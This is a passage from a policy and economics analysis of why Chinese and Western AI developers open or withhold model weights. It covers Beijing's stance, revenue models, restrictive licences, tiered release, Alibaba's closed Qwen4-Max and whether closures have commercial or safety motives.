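Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees. The second of Xi's four main points, directly after openness, was that AI must be secure and controllable. Webster connects this to a 2014 speech in which Xi said that development and security depend on each other, and to a Chinese regulation on generative AI that gives the two equal weight. Even the phrase about open source dates back to the 2017 plan, where it referred to sharing technology in general. On this reading, the government wants both open models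 and control, and hasn't yet decided what to do when they conflict.

Sheehan independently reached a similar view. He would have expected a stronger endorsement if Beijing were fully set on openness, because open models are its best selling point with the countries Xi was addressing. He also noticed Xi closed with a proverb about wise people adapting to change, followed by a call to "forestall loss of control". Sheehan took the proverb as a possible hint that the policy could change with the technology, but admitted he might be reading too much into it.

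Loke makes the best case for the opposing view, arguing that openness is central to all four points and that the speech completes a development that began with the American sanctions of 2018. Articles in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, have also acknowledged that open-source AI is central to China's strength. Loke expects Beijing to avoid a blanket ban and keep encouraging releases by developers who can show that they have taken care.

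But the commitment Loke describes covers sharing know-how and infrastructure as well as weights, and Loke thinks it hardly matters whether future Chinese AI models are open-weight. Loke also expects the government to prohibit "unchecked capabilities" and to explore risk tiers and testing before release. Beijing could keep the commitment in full and still tell a company to withhold a particular model.

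Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China takes a similar position in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. Schaefer thinks Beijing isn't ready to give up open source, because the popularity of Chinese models gives it a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. But Schaefer expects more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

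Webster's reading fits the text better, because one line in old wording, with no pledge attached, is too little to establish a policy for models that don't exist yet. The releases the government has allowed are better evidence of its commitment than Xi's words. Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 but didn't, and Webster infers that officials did not find the risks of those models unacceptable. That inference doesn't extend to a much more capable model.

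Webster doubts that fear of political dissent would change officials' minds. Identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to reach many people in China without being traced, and the most capable models can need hardware worth millions of dollars. Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could more plausibly change officials' minds. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told the *South China Morning Post* (Shen, 2026) that China may judge open models too dangerous to release as their cyber and biological risks approach those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

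In the same month as the speech, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models, after meetings with technology companies about limiting foreign access to the most capable ones. Graylin suggests three ways to reconcile this with what the lab leaders said: the leaders may not have known, officials may disagree among themselves, or the restriction may be narrower than a general move to closed weights. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing for DigiChina, finds it unclear whether officials are worried about AI systems behaving dangerously or about foreigners acquiring Chinese know-how. If they care mainly about know-how, they might block a harmless model that contains valuable techniques and allow a dangerous one that contains none.

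## What Chinese companies gain by giving weights away

The Chinese state's rewards for openness look small, so most of a developer's gain from publishing weights must come from the market. This gain is A in the decision rule, the value of wide adoption. The developer gains when people hear about the company and then join it, invest in it, buy its services or improve its models. Some of these gains grow as a model approaches the frontier, while others shrink.

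### Attention, recruits and investors

In late 2024 Moonshot at times spent more than 100 million yuan a month promoting its Kimi assistant, according to Li (2026), in *杨植麟的 Taste，梁文锋的克制*, a comparison of Moonshot and DeepSeek. Many of the new users collected their sign-up credits and then stopped using the product. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model with open weights, and became famous around the world with hardly any advertising. Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, released the same day, drew little attention.

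R1 was also unusually good at reasoning, so openness doesn't fully explain the attention it received. Frontier models attract attention even when they are closed, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's do. Openness therefore probably adds less to a company's reputation as its models improve, and probably helps little-known companies most.

There is less evidence that open weights help companies recruit. In November 2026, Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, told a conference that the natural thing to do with a better training method is to publish it immediately so that others can test and use it, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster*. Researchers who agree may prefer to work at an open company. But a company can publish papers and code while keeping its weights private, and a frontier laboratory can also offer recruits its best model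 and plenty of computing power. The recruiting benefit of open weights probably shrinks near the frontier too.

Investors have been willing to back companies that give models away. According to The Decoder, reports in April 2026 put DeepSeek's first outside funding at $300 million or more, at a $10 billion valuation. In June the company raised more than twenty times that amount at a valuation above $50 billion. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) reports that Alibaba's shares rose about 7% in Hong Kong when it published the weights of its largest Qwen model in August. In both cases, investors may have been responding more to the models' quality than to their openness. They also expect future profits, so they would have reason to ask for a stronger model to be kept closed if it could earn much more as a closed service.

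### Paid services around a free model

Free weights can advertise the developer's own paid service. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* cites analysts who say few users are likely to run Kimi K3 themselves. Most would then pay someone else to run it, and the developer is an obvious choice.

Z.ai has so far increased its revenue while giving weights away. It publishes its recent flagship models under the permissive MIT licence. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a survey of how Chinese companies are trying to earn money from open models, reports that Z.ai raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026 and usage still grew by 400%. The annual recurring revenue of Z.ai's cloud platform (its current income scaled up to a full year) reached 1.7 billion yuan, about nine times what its cloud API earned in all of 2025.

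DeepSeek did something similar in August. On the day it published new V4-Pro weights under the MIT licence, it raised the peak price of its hosted version from 6 to 27 yuan per million output tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill). MiniMax launched M3 in June at about twice the price of its previous model but halved the price a week later, according to TMTPost's *M4给MiniMax续命*. Free weights bring in paying customers only if those customers can't easily get something as good elsewhere.

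A model near the frontier should attract more of these customers whether it is open or closed, though the company could probably charge them more if it were closed. The gain from attracting customers through open release therefore grows, but P, the profit from staying closed, may grow faster.

Alibaba also earns money by renting out computing. A business that builds on a free Qwen model may run it on Alibaba Cloud and pay for the machines. Alibaba Cloud has reported more than one million companies and individuals using Qwen through Model Studio, its service for building AI applications. A stronger open model increases demand for computing, but it also gives rival cloud companies more reason to host it. Alibaba's gain from releasing models near the frontier therefore depends on how much of the extra demand its own cloud serves.

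Some customers will not send confidential data to a Chinese company, or to any outside server. Liu Dayiheng, who heads the Qwen language model, told the same conference as Gao that open models let these customers keep their data on their own machines. Z.ai earned 534 million of its 724 million yuan in revenue in 2025 from installing models on customers' premises, but a developer can also do that with a closed model under a private contract. Public weights matter more to foreign customers who want no dealings with a Chinese supplier, because they can download the model or rent it from an American host. The developer then earns nothing unless the host pays it.

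Customers' trust probably becomes more valuable near the frontier, because companies would use a better model for more sensitive work. The largest models are also the hardest to run in-house, so more of the customers who value local control will rely on a host in their own country.

Outsiders also improve open models. Liu mentions work on minority languages, specialised uses and unusual chips, which a leading company might neglect. Wallstreetcn's technical account of the Qwen3.8 release, *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, reports that the company Inferact made compressed versions that run on a single server node, while the full model needs at least two. This gave Alibaba a model that more customers could afford to run, but it also made the model cheaper to run for anyone who wants to misuse it.

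This help becomes harder to obtain as models grow, because fewer outsiders can afford to experiment with them. A leader also has less to learn from weaker competitors, as Mladenovic and colleagues' model of the race predicts. Some outside help doesn't require public weights. By early November, developers had written about 35,000 plug-ins for Harness, DeepSeek's software for running AI agents. Because they attach to the software around a model, they could work with a closed one.

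### Too few chips for the demand

A Chinese developer that is short of computing power gives up less revenue by releasing its model's weights, because it could not have served every customer anyway. After Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 early in 2026, it had more demand than it could serve and quickly had to tighten limits on customers' API usage. Some business clients offered tens of millions of dollars in spending commitments and prepayments to secure priority, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026).

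A developer short of chips may lose no sales by publishing its model's weights. Suppose customers want 100 units of work from a model and its developer has enough chips for 30. If the model stays closed, the developer sells 30 units and turns the rest away. If it publishes the weights, other hosts might take 60 units, but the remaining 40 are more than it can supply, so it still sells 30. If it had enough chips for 90 units, the same release would cut its sales from 90 to 40.

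The example holds the price fixed, so it understates the revenue a developer loses by opening its weights. A closed developer with scarce capacity could charge more. If it could double its price, its 30 units would earn as much as 60 did before, but opening the weights would let other hosts compete that premium away. The chip shortage therefore reduces the revenue lost by opening but doesn't eliminate the loss. DeepSeek charges more at busy hours, which suggests that a developer can sometimes ration its service by price even when others are free to host the same model, at least if those hosts are short of chips too.

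The shortage may ease. MiniMax attributes part of its difficulty to China's limited supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. It designed its M4 model, launched in December, to keep most of a conversation's working data on ordinary solid-state drives. The company says the new design generates text eight times as fast as before. M4 also runs on processors from Huawei and from Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head. DeepSeek plans to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*, TMTPost's profile of the company's new strategy.

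Each of these changes lets a developer serve more customers itself, which gives it less reason to let others serve its model. A near-frontier model has the opposite effect because more people want to use it. If demand grows faster than the supply of chips, the shortage will continue to favour open release, but it would also raise the price a closed developer could charge.

### How DeepSeek pays for its research

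DeepSeek has been under less pressure than its competitors to earn money from its models. Liang describes its consumer and business products as by-products of its pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Before the first funding round, he told investors that basic research took priority over short-term profit.

Frontier research still costs money. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed DeepSeek and prompted it to seek outside funds, according to The Information (2026). Reports of the resulting investments differ on the amounts and the investors, mostly because they date from different stages of the negotiations.

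DeepSeek's first external funding round raised slightly more than 50 billion yuan. The best evidence on the round is a stock exchange disclosure by Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker whose subsidiary holds a small indirect stake in DeepSeek. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) used this disclosure to report a valuation of more than 350 billion yuan, including the new money. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) lists the main contributions.

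| Investor in the first round | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 |
| Tencent | 10 |
| CATL | 5 |
| JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital | 3 each |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 1 |

These sums come to 45 billion, which leaves at least 5 billion for smaller investors. The state's AI fund put in about 2% of the round. The May report that a state chip fund was leading the investment came before the deal closed, and accounts of the completed round don't include that fund among the main backers.

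DeepSeek's second funding round grew during negotiations. The company first sought about 50 billion yuan. In early October, China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026) put the figure at 80 billion or more, and by November TMTPost had it at 105.5 billion, with Tencent and CATL contributing 10 billion each. The dollar figures are consistent with the last total. Sacra, an investment research site, cites $15.9 billion at a $90 billion valuation, and Radar Digital's *DeepSeek reportedly raised US$ 15 billion with Tencent and CATL* (2026) gives a valuation of about $75 billion, excluding the new money.

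As of 20 November, DeepSeek had still not announced the details. By then, official registration records showed Tencent, CATL, China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. TMTPost also names the chipmakers SMIC and CXMT. The two telecoms companies are state-owned, so public money may make up a larger share of this round than of the first.

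The rounds total about 156 billion yuan ($23 billion). Most outside investors in the first round have no votes, so they can't force Liang to keep a model's weights closed. This arrangement may not last, because DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities to prepare for a possible listing in Shanghai, and public shareholders might care more about sales.

### Companies that need revenue sooner

Moonshot has less money and a greater need for customers. According to Trend Hunter's *Moonshot AI Raises $2B for Its Kimi K2.6 Product* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, its annual recurring revenue passed $100 million in early March 2026 and $200 million in April, and it raised about $2 billion at a $20 billion valuation. Investors therefore valued it at roughly a hundred times its annual recurring revenue, which makes sense only if they expect it to earn far more later.

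MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, publishes fuller accounts. In the first half of the year its revenue almost quadrupled to $116.6 million, but it made a net loss of $358 million. Its gross profit, the revenue left after the direct costs of providing its services, was $20.8 million, and it spent $297 million on research. At the end of June it had $1.32 billion in cash. Its adjusted loss for the six months was $293 million, and if it kept losing money at that rate, the cash would last a little over two years.

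Investors have reacted quickly to signs of whether users will pay. After the trouble over M3's price, JPMorgan cut its target for MiniMax's shares from HK$1,100 to HK$400. The shares fell from a peak of HK$1,330 in March to HK$86.80 in November, although falling AI valuations and the end of a ban on sales by early shareholders also contributed. They rose almost 40% in the two trading days around M4's launch. A company under this kind of scrutiny would find it hard to give away a model that could earn large sums as a closed service.

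Z.ai can more easily afford to publish weights because it earns income from private installations. Alibaba can afford it most easily, because its other businesses can fund its AI research. Yet Alibaba has tried to collect more from the companies that profit from Qwen, and it later kept Qwen4-Max closed.

### Rival hosts and the new licences

A company that hosts someone else's open model doesn't have to recover the cost of training it. Together and Fireworks in the United States and SiliconFlow in China have built businesses running such models. Liang reportedly told investors that outside hosts could not match DeepSeek's operating costs, but the company's August price rise gave them more room to undercut it. Makers of open-source software faced the same problem. From 2018 onwards, MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp changed their licences because cloud companies were selling their products as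 services without paying them.

Chinese AI developers have begun to tighten their licences. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, its licence only required very large products to display the model's name (Willison, 2026). The licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement. Alibaba also changed its terms during 2026.

In early August Alibaba was planning to charge large commercial users of its next open Qwen model a share of the revenue they earned from it, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026). The percentage was still under negotiation. Until then Alibaba had generally charged only customers who used the models on its own cloud.

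The licence released with the weights on 13 August requires some companies to get separate permission before any commercial use. This requirement applies to companies that sell access to AI models or offer an "AI work assistant", which mainly means a tool for programming or office work, if their whole corporate group has earned more than $50 million in any twelve consecutive months. Any revenue share would be set in a separate agreement. Two weeks later Alibaba published another model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose licence requires all such companies to get permission, whatever their revenue.

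| Open model | Licence | Who needs separate permission for commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | MIT | Nobody |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | Nobody |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max | Custom | Model hosts and makers of work assistants with group revenue above $50 million |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Custom | All model hosts and makers of work assistants |
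| Moonshot Kimi K3 | Custom | Model hosts with group revenue above $20 million |
| MiniMax M3 | Custom | Products with annual revenue above $20 million |

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* licence has a similar threshold, which counts the whole group's revenue, including income unrelated to Kimi. A start-up that earns $19 million a year entirely from hosting K3 owes Moonshot nothing, while a cloud company with billions in other sales needs an agreement before serving its first K3 customer. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. SiliconFlow, China's largest independent host, earned only about $7.7 million in 2025, well below the threshold. In China the terms therefore mainly affect large platforms such as ByteDance's Volcano Engine and Baidu's cloud.

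Alibaba also reserves some features for paying customers. The downloadable Qwen3.8 handles only text, whereas the paid version also accepts images, includes built-in tools and can take in about a million tokens at once by default. These features give customers a reason to pay, but anyone who downloads the model still gets its programming ability.

Restrictive terms can drive users away. In April, MiniMax banned commercial use of its M2.7 model without written permission, then relaxed the terms for M3 two months later after developers complained. As long as DeepSeek and Z.ai publish comparable models under the MIT licence, a host that dislikes Moonshot's or Alibaba's conditions can switch. A developer with a clear lead could insist on stricter terms.

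### Licence fees and the decision to open

Moonshot has asked for as much as 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3. The talks were still at an early stage in late August, without an agreement, according to Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*. Smaller hosts have already signed agreements. The chief executive of DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, confirmed a paid arrangement that includes technical support and early access to Moonshot's next models.

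The 30% share of a host's sales that Moonshot is seeking could be worth more to it than serving the same customers itself. MiniMax's gross margin in the first half of 2026 was 17.9%, so $100 of sales left it about $18 before research costs. With a 30% share, Moonshot would get $30 from $100 of a host's sales without using its own chips. The two companies' costs may differ, and the large cloud providers may never agree to 30%. Still, the comparison shows why a developer with few chips might want American companies to run its best model.

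Such fees would weaken the commercial reason for closing a model near the frontier. In the decision rule's illustrative numbers, the developer of such a model earns 90 by keeping it closed, while opening it is worth 60. Licence fees of more than 30 would lead the developer to open the model, even though it was just as dangerous. A developer could also collect fees without publishing the weights, by licensing them privately to hosts. It would lose the attention and outside improvements that come with a public download but keep control over who had the model.

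The new licences do little to prevent misuse. Moonshot's licence requires users to obey the law, but its detailed conditions concern revenue and branding. Liu, the head of Qwen, acknowledged in November that an open release is irreversible and lacks outside protection. He recommended better laws, industry standards and security infrastructure instead of restrictions on the models. That approach would leave others to do and pay for much of the work of preventing harm.

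Legal liability has changed a release, though. MiniMax's licence for its H3 video model excludes users in the United States, which the company's head of developer relations attributed to a copyright lawsuit by Hollywood studios. In that case λ, the share of the harm that the developer bears, was large enough to affect the licence, because the studios could identify the company and sue it. Victims of a cyberattack would find it much harder to prove which model the attacker used.

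## Opening smaller models and keeping the flagship closed

Many developers that publish weights use tiered release, which means they open some models, usually smaller or older ones, and keep the most capable closed for paying customers. This lets a developer avoid part of the choice in the decision rule, because the open models bring in users and outside improvements (A) while the flagship still earns the profit of a closed service (P).

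Keeping the flagship closed can also look like a safety measure, because the developer's filters and monitoring still apply to its most capable model. Alibaba opened its largest model in August 2026 and kept the next one closed in November. Most of the evidence suggests a sales motive, though Alibaba has never explained the change.

### Four ways to hold something back

Developers most often use size to decide which models to open, releasing the smaller ones. In 2026, Alibaba published Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which have 27 billion and 35 billion parameters (another word for weights), but kept Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview closed, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*.

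Other developers wait before releasing the weights of their flagship models. Elon Musk's company xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when Musk described it as the company's best model of 2024.

A developer can also release a less finished version of its model. It may publish the base model, which is trained on a very large amount of text, and sell the version best tuned to follow instructions or carry out long tasks. Alibaba held back less with Qwen3.8, whose open version is fully tuned but has fewer features than the paid one. Wallstreetcn calls this a common pattern and gives MiniMax's H3 video model as another example. MiniMax kept on its own servers the parts of H3 that interpret a user's source material and produce high-resolution output.

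Restrictive licences, such as those for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, create a tier on paper, since everyone can still download the same files.

| What the developer does | What outsiders lack | How a determined user could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Opens only smaller models | The largest model | Wait for a better small model |
| Opens models after a delay | The newest model | Wait |
| Opens a version with less tuning or fewer features | The best-tuned version and its tools | Tune the open model and add tools |
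| Attaches a restrictive licence | Permission for some commercial uses | Ignore the licence |

Only the first two withhold the underlying ability, and only temporarily. Tuning a very large base model is expensive, so keeping the tuned version closed may stop an individual but is unlikely to stop a well-funded group.

### Alibaba's Max models

Alibaba has long sold its largest models under the name Max while publishing smaller ones.

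| Model | Launch | Parameters | API price per million tokens, input / output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1 trillion | $1.20 / $6.00 | Closed |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Mid-2026 | Undisclosed | $2.50 / $7.50 | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | $2.00 / $6.00 | Open, with fewer features |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | 2.4 trillion | $1.50 / $4.50 | Closed |

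*Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* reports that Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max scored just behind the company's open Qwen3-235B-A22B, a model less than a quarter of its size, on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. If Alibaba had been closing models because of their capabilities, it would have had as much reason to withhold the smaller one.

Qwen3.7-Max was a stronger product and ranked first among Chinese models on the same company's index. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* interprets the model's closed weights as an attempt to earn revenue from the top models, even if fewer people use them. Alibaba had also begun charging for Qwen Code, its programming tool, and the Qwen team's leadership had changed.

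Alibaba then reversed course for one model, Qwen3.8. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *Is Alibaba’s Qwen3.8-Max China’s next top AI model?* (Nusca, 2026) reported that no model had drawn as much attention since DeepSeek's R1. Within days of the launch, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 and promised to open its weights, according to *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model* (Constantin, 2026). The company began selling access on 2 August and published the weights on 13 August, four weeks after K3's launch. The timing suggests that Alibaba was responding to Moonshot, though it may have planned the release earlier. While Alibaba had kept its best models closed, Moonshot and Z.ai had been taking turns as the leading open developer, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

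Three months later Alibaba went back to a closed flagship with Qwen4-Max. It offered the model in a limited preview from 11 November and to all customers from 16 November, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same number as Qwen3.8-Max, but uses only 71 billion of them for each token, down from 95 billion, which makes it cheaper to run. Alibaba cut its prices by a quarter and promised to open small and mid-sized Qwen4 models one after another, but gave no sizes or dates for them, according to 凤凰网's *阿里发布Qwen4-Max* (2026).

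Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed, returning to its usual practice for Max models after one exception, Qwen3.8-Max. Qwen's page for the downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max describes it as the first of its class to be open. Before that, Alibaba had several times opened the best model in its open range while keeping a larger Max model closed. Wallstreetcn traces this split to 2024, when Alibaba offered Qwen-Max-0428 only through its own services. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the closed weights with those of "earlier Qwen flagships", but Qwen3.8-Max was the only earlier Max model with open weights. The confusion arises partly because "flagship" can mean either the best open model or the larger Max model.

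### What Alibaba has said about the closure

Alibaba's launch post for Qwen4-Max does not mention publishing the flagship's weights, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a detailed reading of the post on a Korean developers' forum. The chief executive, Wu Yongming, did not mention publishing the weights either in his opening remarks to investors on 19 November, as transcribed in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会：正使用自研芯片训练下一代新模型，AI产品年化收入已超过100亿美元* (2026).

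Wu came closer to giving a reason later in the call. National Business Daily's *阿里巴巴吴泳铭* (2026) reports Wu's view that an application without a distinctive, stronger model of its own may struggle to keep its users, and that applications built on the same model are easy to replace. Wu was comparing the importance of models and applications and did not mention weights, but the argument applies directly to them, because any competitor could build an application on Alibaba's best model if Alibaba published it.

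Alibaba also had more AI revenue to protect than before. Its AI products earned 17.9 billion yuan in the quarter, an annual rate of more than $10 billion, and made up 49% of the cloud unit's recurring revenue from outside customers. The company is making more of its own AI chips, which eases the shortage that had been a reason to release models openly.

Qwen4-Max's lead over open models was less clear. PyTorchKR found that it came first on only four of sixteen benchmarks in Alibaba's published scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, it scored 48.5, while Kimi K3.1, from a family that Moonshot publishes openly, scored 67.2. Habibi found that developers tend to close models that are well ahead of the best open one, but this can only partly explain why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed. Alibaba's large base of cloud customers may matter more, since many of them will buy a model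 that is close to the best if it comes with their other cloud services.

Alibaba did take steps against misuse, but they don't explain why it kept the weights closed. According to Stan, the company kept training data on defensive tasks, such as finding and fixing software flaws, and removed data meant to improve attack skills. It also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Leaving data out of training is one of the few protections that still work after someone downloads the weights, so it would have made Qwen4-Max safer to publish.

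### OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Meta

OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, and launched the stronger GPT-5 as a closed model two days later. At the end of 2026, gpt-oss was still OpenAI's main open family, although its closed models had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI could let its open models fall this far behind its flagship because it earns its money from closed access.

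Google has kept a steadier division between its closed Gemini models and its open Gemma models, which are small enough to run on a single processor or, in some versions, a phone. A developer who starts with Gemma and later needs a stronger model can move to Gemini, so Gemma also serves as advertising for Gemini.

Mistral has changed its policy on releasing its largest models. It began in 2023 with a small open model, kept its first Mistral Large closed in 2024, and published Mistral Large 3 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence in December 2025. Mistral has not led the frontier, so keeping that model closed would probably have earned it less than OpenAI or Google earn by keeping their flagships closed.

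Meta's release policy changed more than the others'. In July 2024 it published Llama 3.1 405B, then its largest and best model, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that openness cost Meta little because selling access to models was not its business. A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing new safety concerns. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model and said it hoped to open later versions. By the end of the year it was publishing weights again, with Muse Spark Open, but it no longer routinely opened its best model.

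Meta cited safety as a reason for becoming more selective about which models it opened, but its commercial position had also changed. It had spent heavily on a new AI laboratory after the disappointing reception of Llama 4, and a competitive closed model would give it something to sell. Zuckerberg may have meant what he wrote about safety, but the decision could still have been mainly commercial.

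### Telling a commercial closure from a safety one

A company's silence about why it withheld a model's weights is better evidence of its motive than a claim that the model was too dangerous to publish. A company with purely commercial motives might make that claim anyway, because it makes the model seem powerful and the developer responsible. A company that had withheld its weights for safety would have little reason to hide it. Alibaba's silence is therefore evidence against a safety motive, though not conclusive, since a Chinese company might also want to avoid drawing officials' attention to a dangerous model.

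Published tests are harder to fake. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI made a version of the larger model as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity through further training, and reported that this version stayed below its High threshold. Outsiders can criticise such a test, and a worse result would have given OpenAI a stated reason to withhold the model. Qwen's page for the open Qwen3.8 lists more than thirty benchmarks of programming, office work and general knowledge, but no tests of whether the model helps with weapons or cyberattacks. Without a danger test from August to compare against, nobody outside Alibaba can check whether the company kept Qwen4-Max closed because it did worse on such a test.

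If a company keeps models closed for safety, its choice of which ones to close should depend on their dangerous capabilities, even when that splits its product range awkwardly. Alibaba's choice follows the Max name. In August 2026 it published Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on a good home computer, with all its features under Apache 2.0. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives this small open model a score of 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, higher than the 47 for Qwen3.7-Max, the closed flagship that Alibaba had launched only about two months before Qwen3.8-Max.

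Alibaba's release of the closed Qwen4-Max also suggests that it did not see the model as exceptionally dangerous. A developer worried about cyberattacks might start with vetted defenders and widen access slowly, but Alibaba opened the model to general customers after five days and lowered the price. It could still have had some concern about misuse, because it can filter requests on its servers.

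A developer's response to a rival catching up is more ambiguous evidence of its motives. If it kept its model closed for commercial reasons, it should have less reason to do so once customers can get something similar for free. Alibaba's response to Kimi K3 fits this. But a developer that judges safety by marginal risk would also release its model once an equally dangerous one was public. Outsiders can tell these motives apart only if the developer shows its comparison of the risks. If the developer has set a fixed capability limit, its weights should stay closed whatever rivals do.

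Together, these signs make a commercial motive for keeping Qwen4-Max closed much more likely than a safety one. Chinese laboratory leaders had described Alibaba's earlier turn towards closed models as a business decision. A published test showing that Qwen4-Max had crossed a dangerous capability threshold would be good reason to reconsider this conclusion.

### Why the open tier can still become dangerous

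As flagship models improve, developers also have to improve their smaller open models, or users will choose a rival's. The open models can therefore eventually cross a fixed capability threshold, even while they remain weaker than the flagships.

Suppose a developer's flagship first becomes able to give serious help with a cyberattack in January, and its open models trail the flagship by eight months. The open models then reach the same ability in September. Keeping the flagship closed has delayed the danger by eight months, but nothing stops the September release unless the developer also checks its open models for dangerous abilities.

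The gap can be much shorter than that. Qwen3.8-27B overtook Qwen3.7-Max on general ability within a few months. Dangerous abilities may not follow the same schedule, which is a reason to test each one separately. Small models store less factual knowledge than large ones, so they may lag further in biology than in programming, where skill matters more than recall.

Developers also pass abilities down deliberately. In distillation, a large model produces answers or worked solutions, and a smaller model learns from them. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes Qwen3.8-27B as distilled from the larger model. Alibaba has said that the coming open Qwen4 models will share Qwen4-Max's lineage and training methods, so they will probably have some of the closed flagship's abilities. Leaving attack data out of the open models' training would do more to limit their misuse than keeping the flagship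 closed.

When a small model has the ability, more people can use it, because a model like Qwen3.8-27B can run on consumer hardware. Open Qwen models also spread widely. Alibaba counts more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen models and over 300,000 models derived from them, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.

The delay still has some value, because it gives defenders a head start and lets the developer study misuse before opening its next model. A developer that closed its flagship for commercial reasons can also use the delay to study misuse, but it has no commercial reason to do so.

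Another strong open rival like Kimi K3 could lead Alibaba to open its flagship again, however dangerous that flagship was.

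## Undercutting rivals' closed models

When Moonshot published Kimi K3, Alibaba had less to gain from keeping its flagship closed, and closed developers in the United States faced the same free competitor. Moonshot had its own reasons for the release, but a company or a government could also publish a model mainly to reduce its rivals' earnings. In the decision rule, the gain from doing this would add to A if a company profits from the rival's loss, and to S if a state rewards it. A rival loses most when the free model is nearly as good as its own best one, so this motive gets stronger as open models become more capable, and possibly more dangerous.

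### Why a company might want models to be cheap

Economists call two products complements when people use them together, like printers and ink. If printers get cheaper, people buy more ink. In 2002 the software writer Joel Spolsky argued that companies should therefore try to "commoditize" their products' complements, which means making them cheap and interchangeable. One of his examples was IBM, which supported free software because it was turning into a consulting business.

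Meta applied this idea to AI in 2024. It earns nearly all its money from advertising, and better AI makes its apps more attractive whoever trains the model. In an essay published with Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg wrote that developers could run the model for about half the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4o. He expected outside improvements to save Meta money, as they had when it published its data-centre designs. He also did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI as it depended on Apple's phones. Meta had little to lose, since it didn't sell access to its models. Fortune (2025) notes that most leading laboratories have more to lose, because rivals could copy or commoditise the technology they sell.

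Meta's own models then lost ground to free competitors. In *Flooding the AI Frontier*, the blogger bturtel points out that Llama 4 failed to beat smaller and cheaper Chinese open-weight models, and asks why anyone would spend billions on a model when a better one might be released for free tomorrow.

Nvidia now has the clearest reason to want cheap models. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* says Nvidia can offer powerful open models at low cost because its main goal is to sell chips, and that this could put pressure on Anthropic's prices. Alibaba has a similar reason because it rents out computing power. Moonshot and MiniMax mostly sell access to their models, so falling model prices hurt them too. And if they weaken OpenAI, all of its other competitors benefit as well.

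A state could gain in ways that a company can't. China's government benefits when any Chinese factory, chipmaker or cloud company sells more, and it might also want American laboratories to have less money for models with military uses. *Two Loops*, a working paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, argues that China's open approach reinforces its industrial dominance (Luong, 2026). Low prices and open weights bring in users, whose adaptations improve the models and attract more users.

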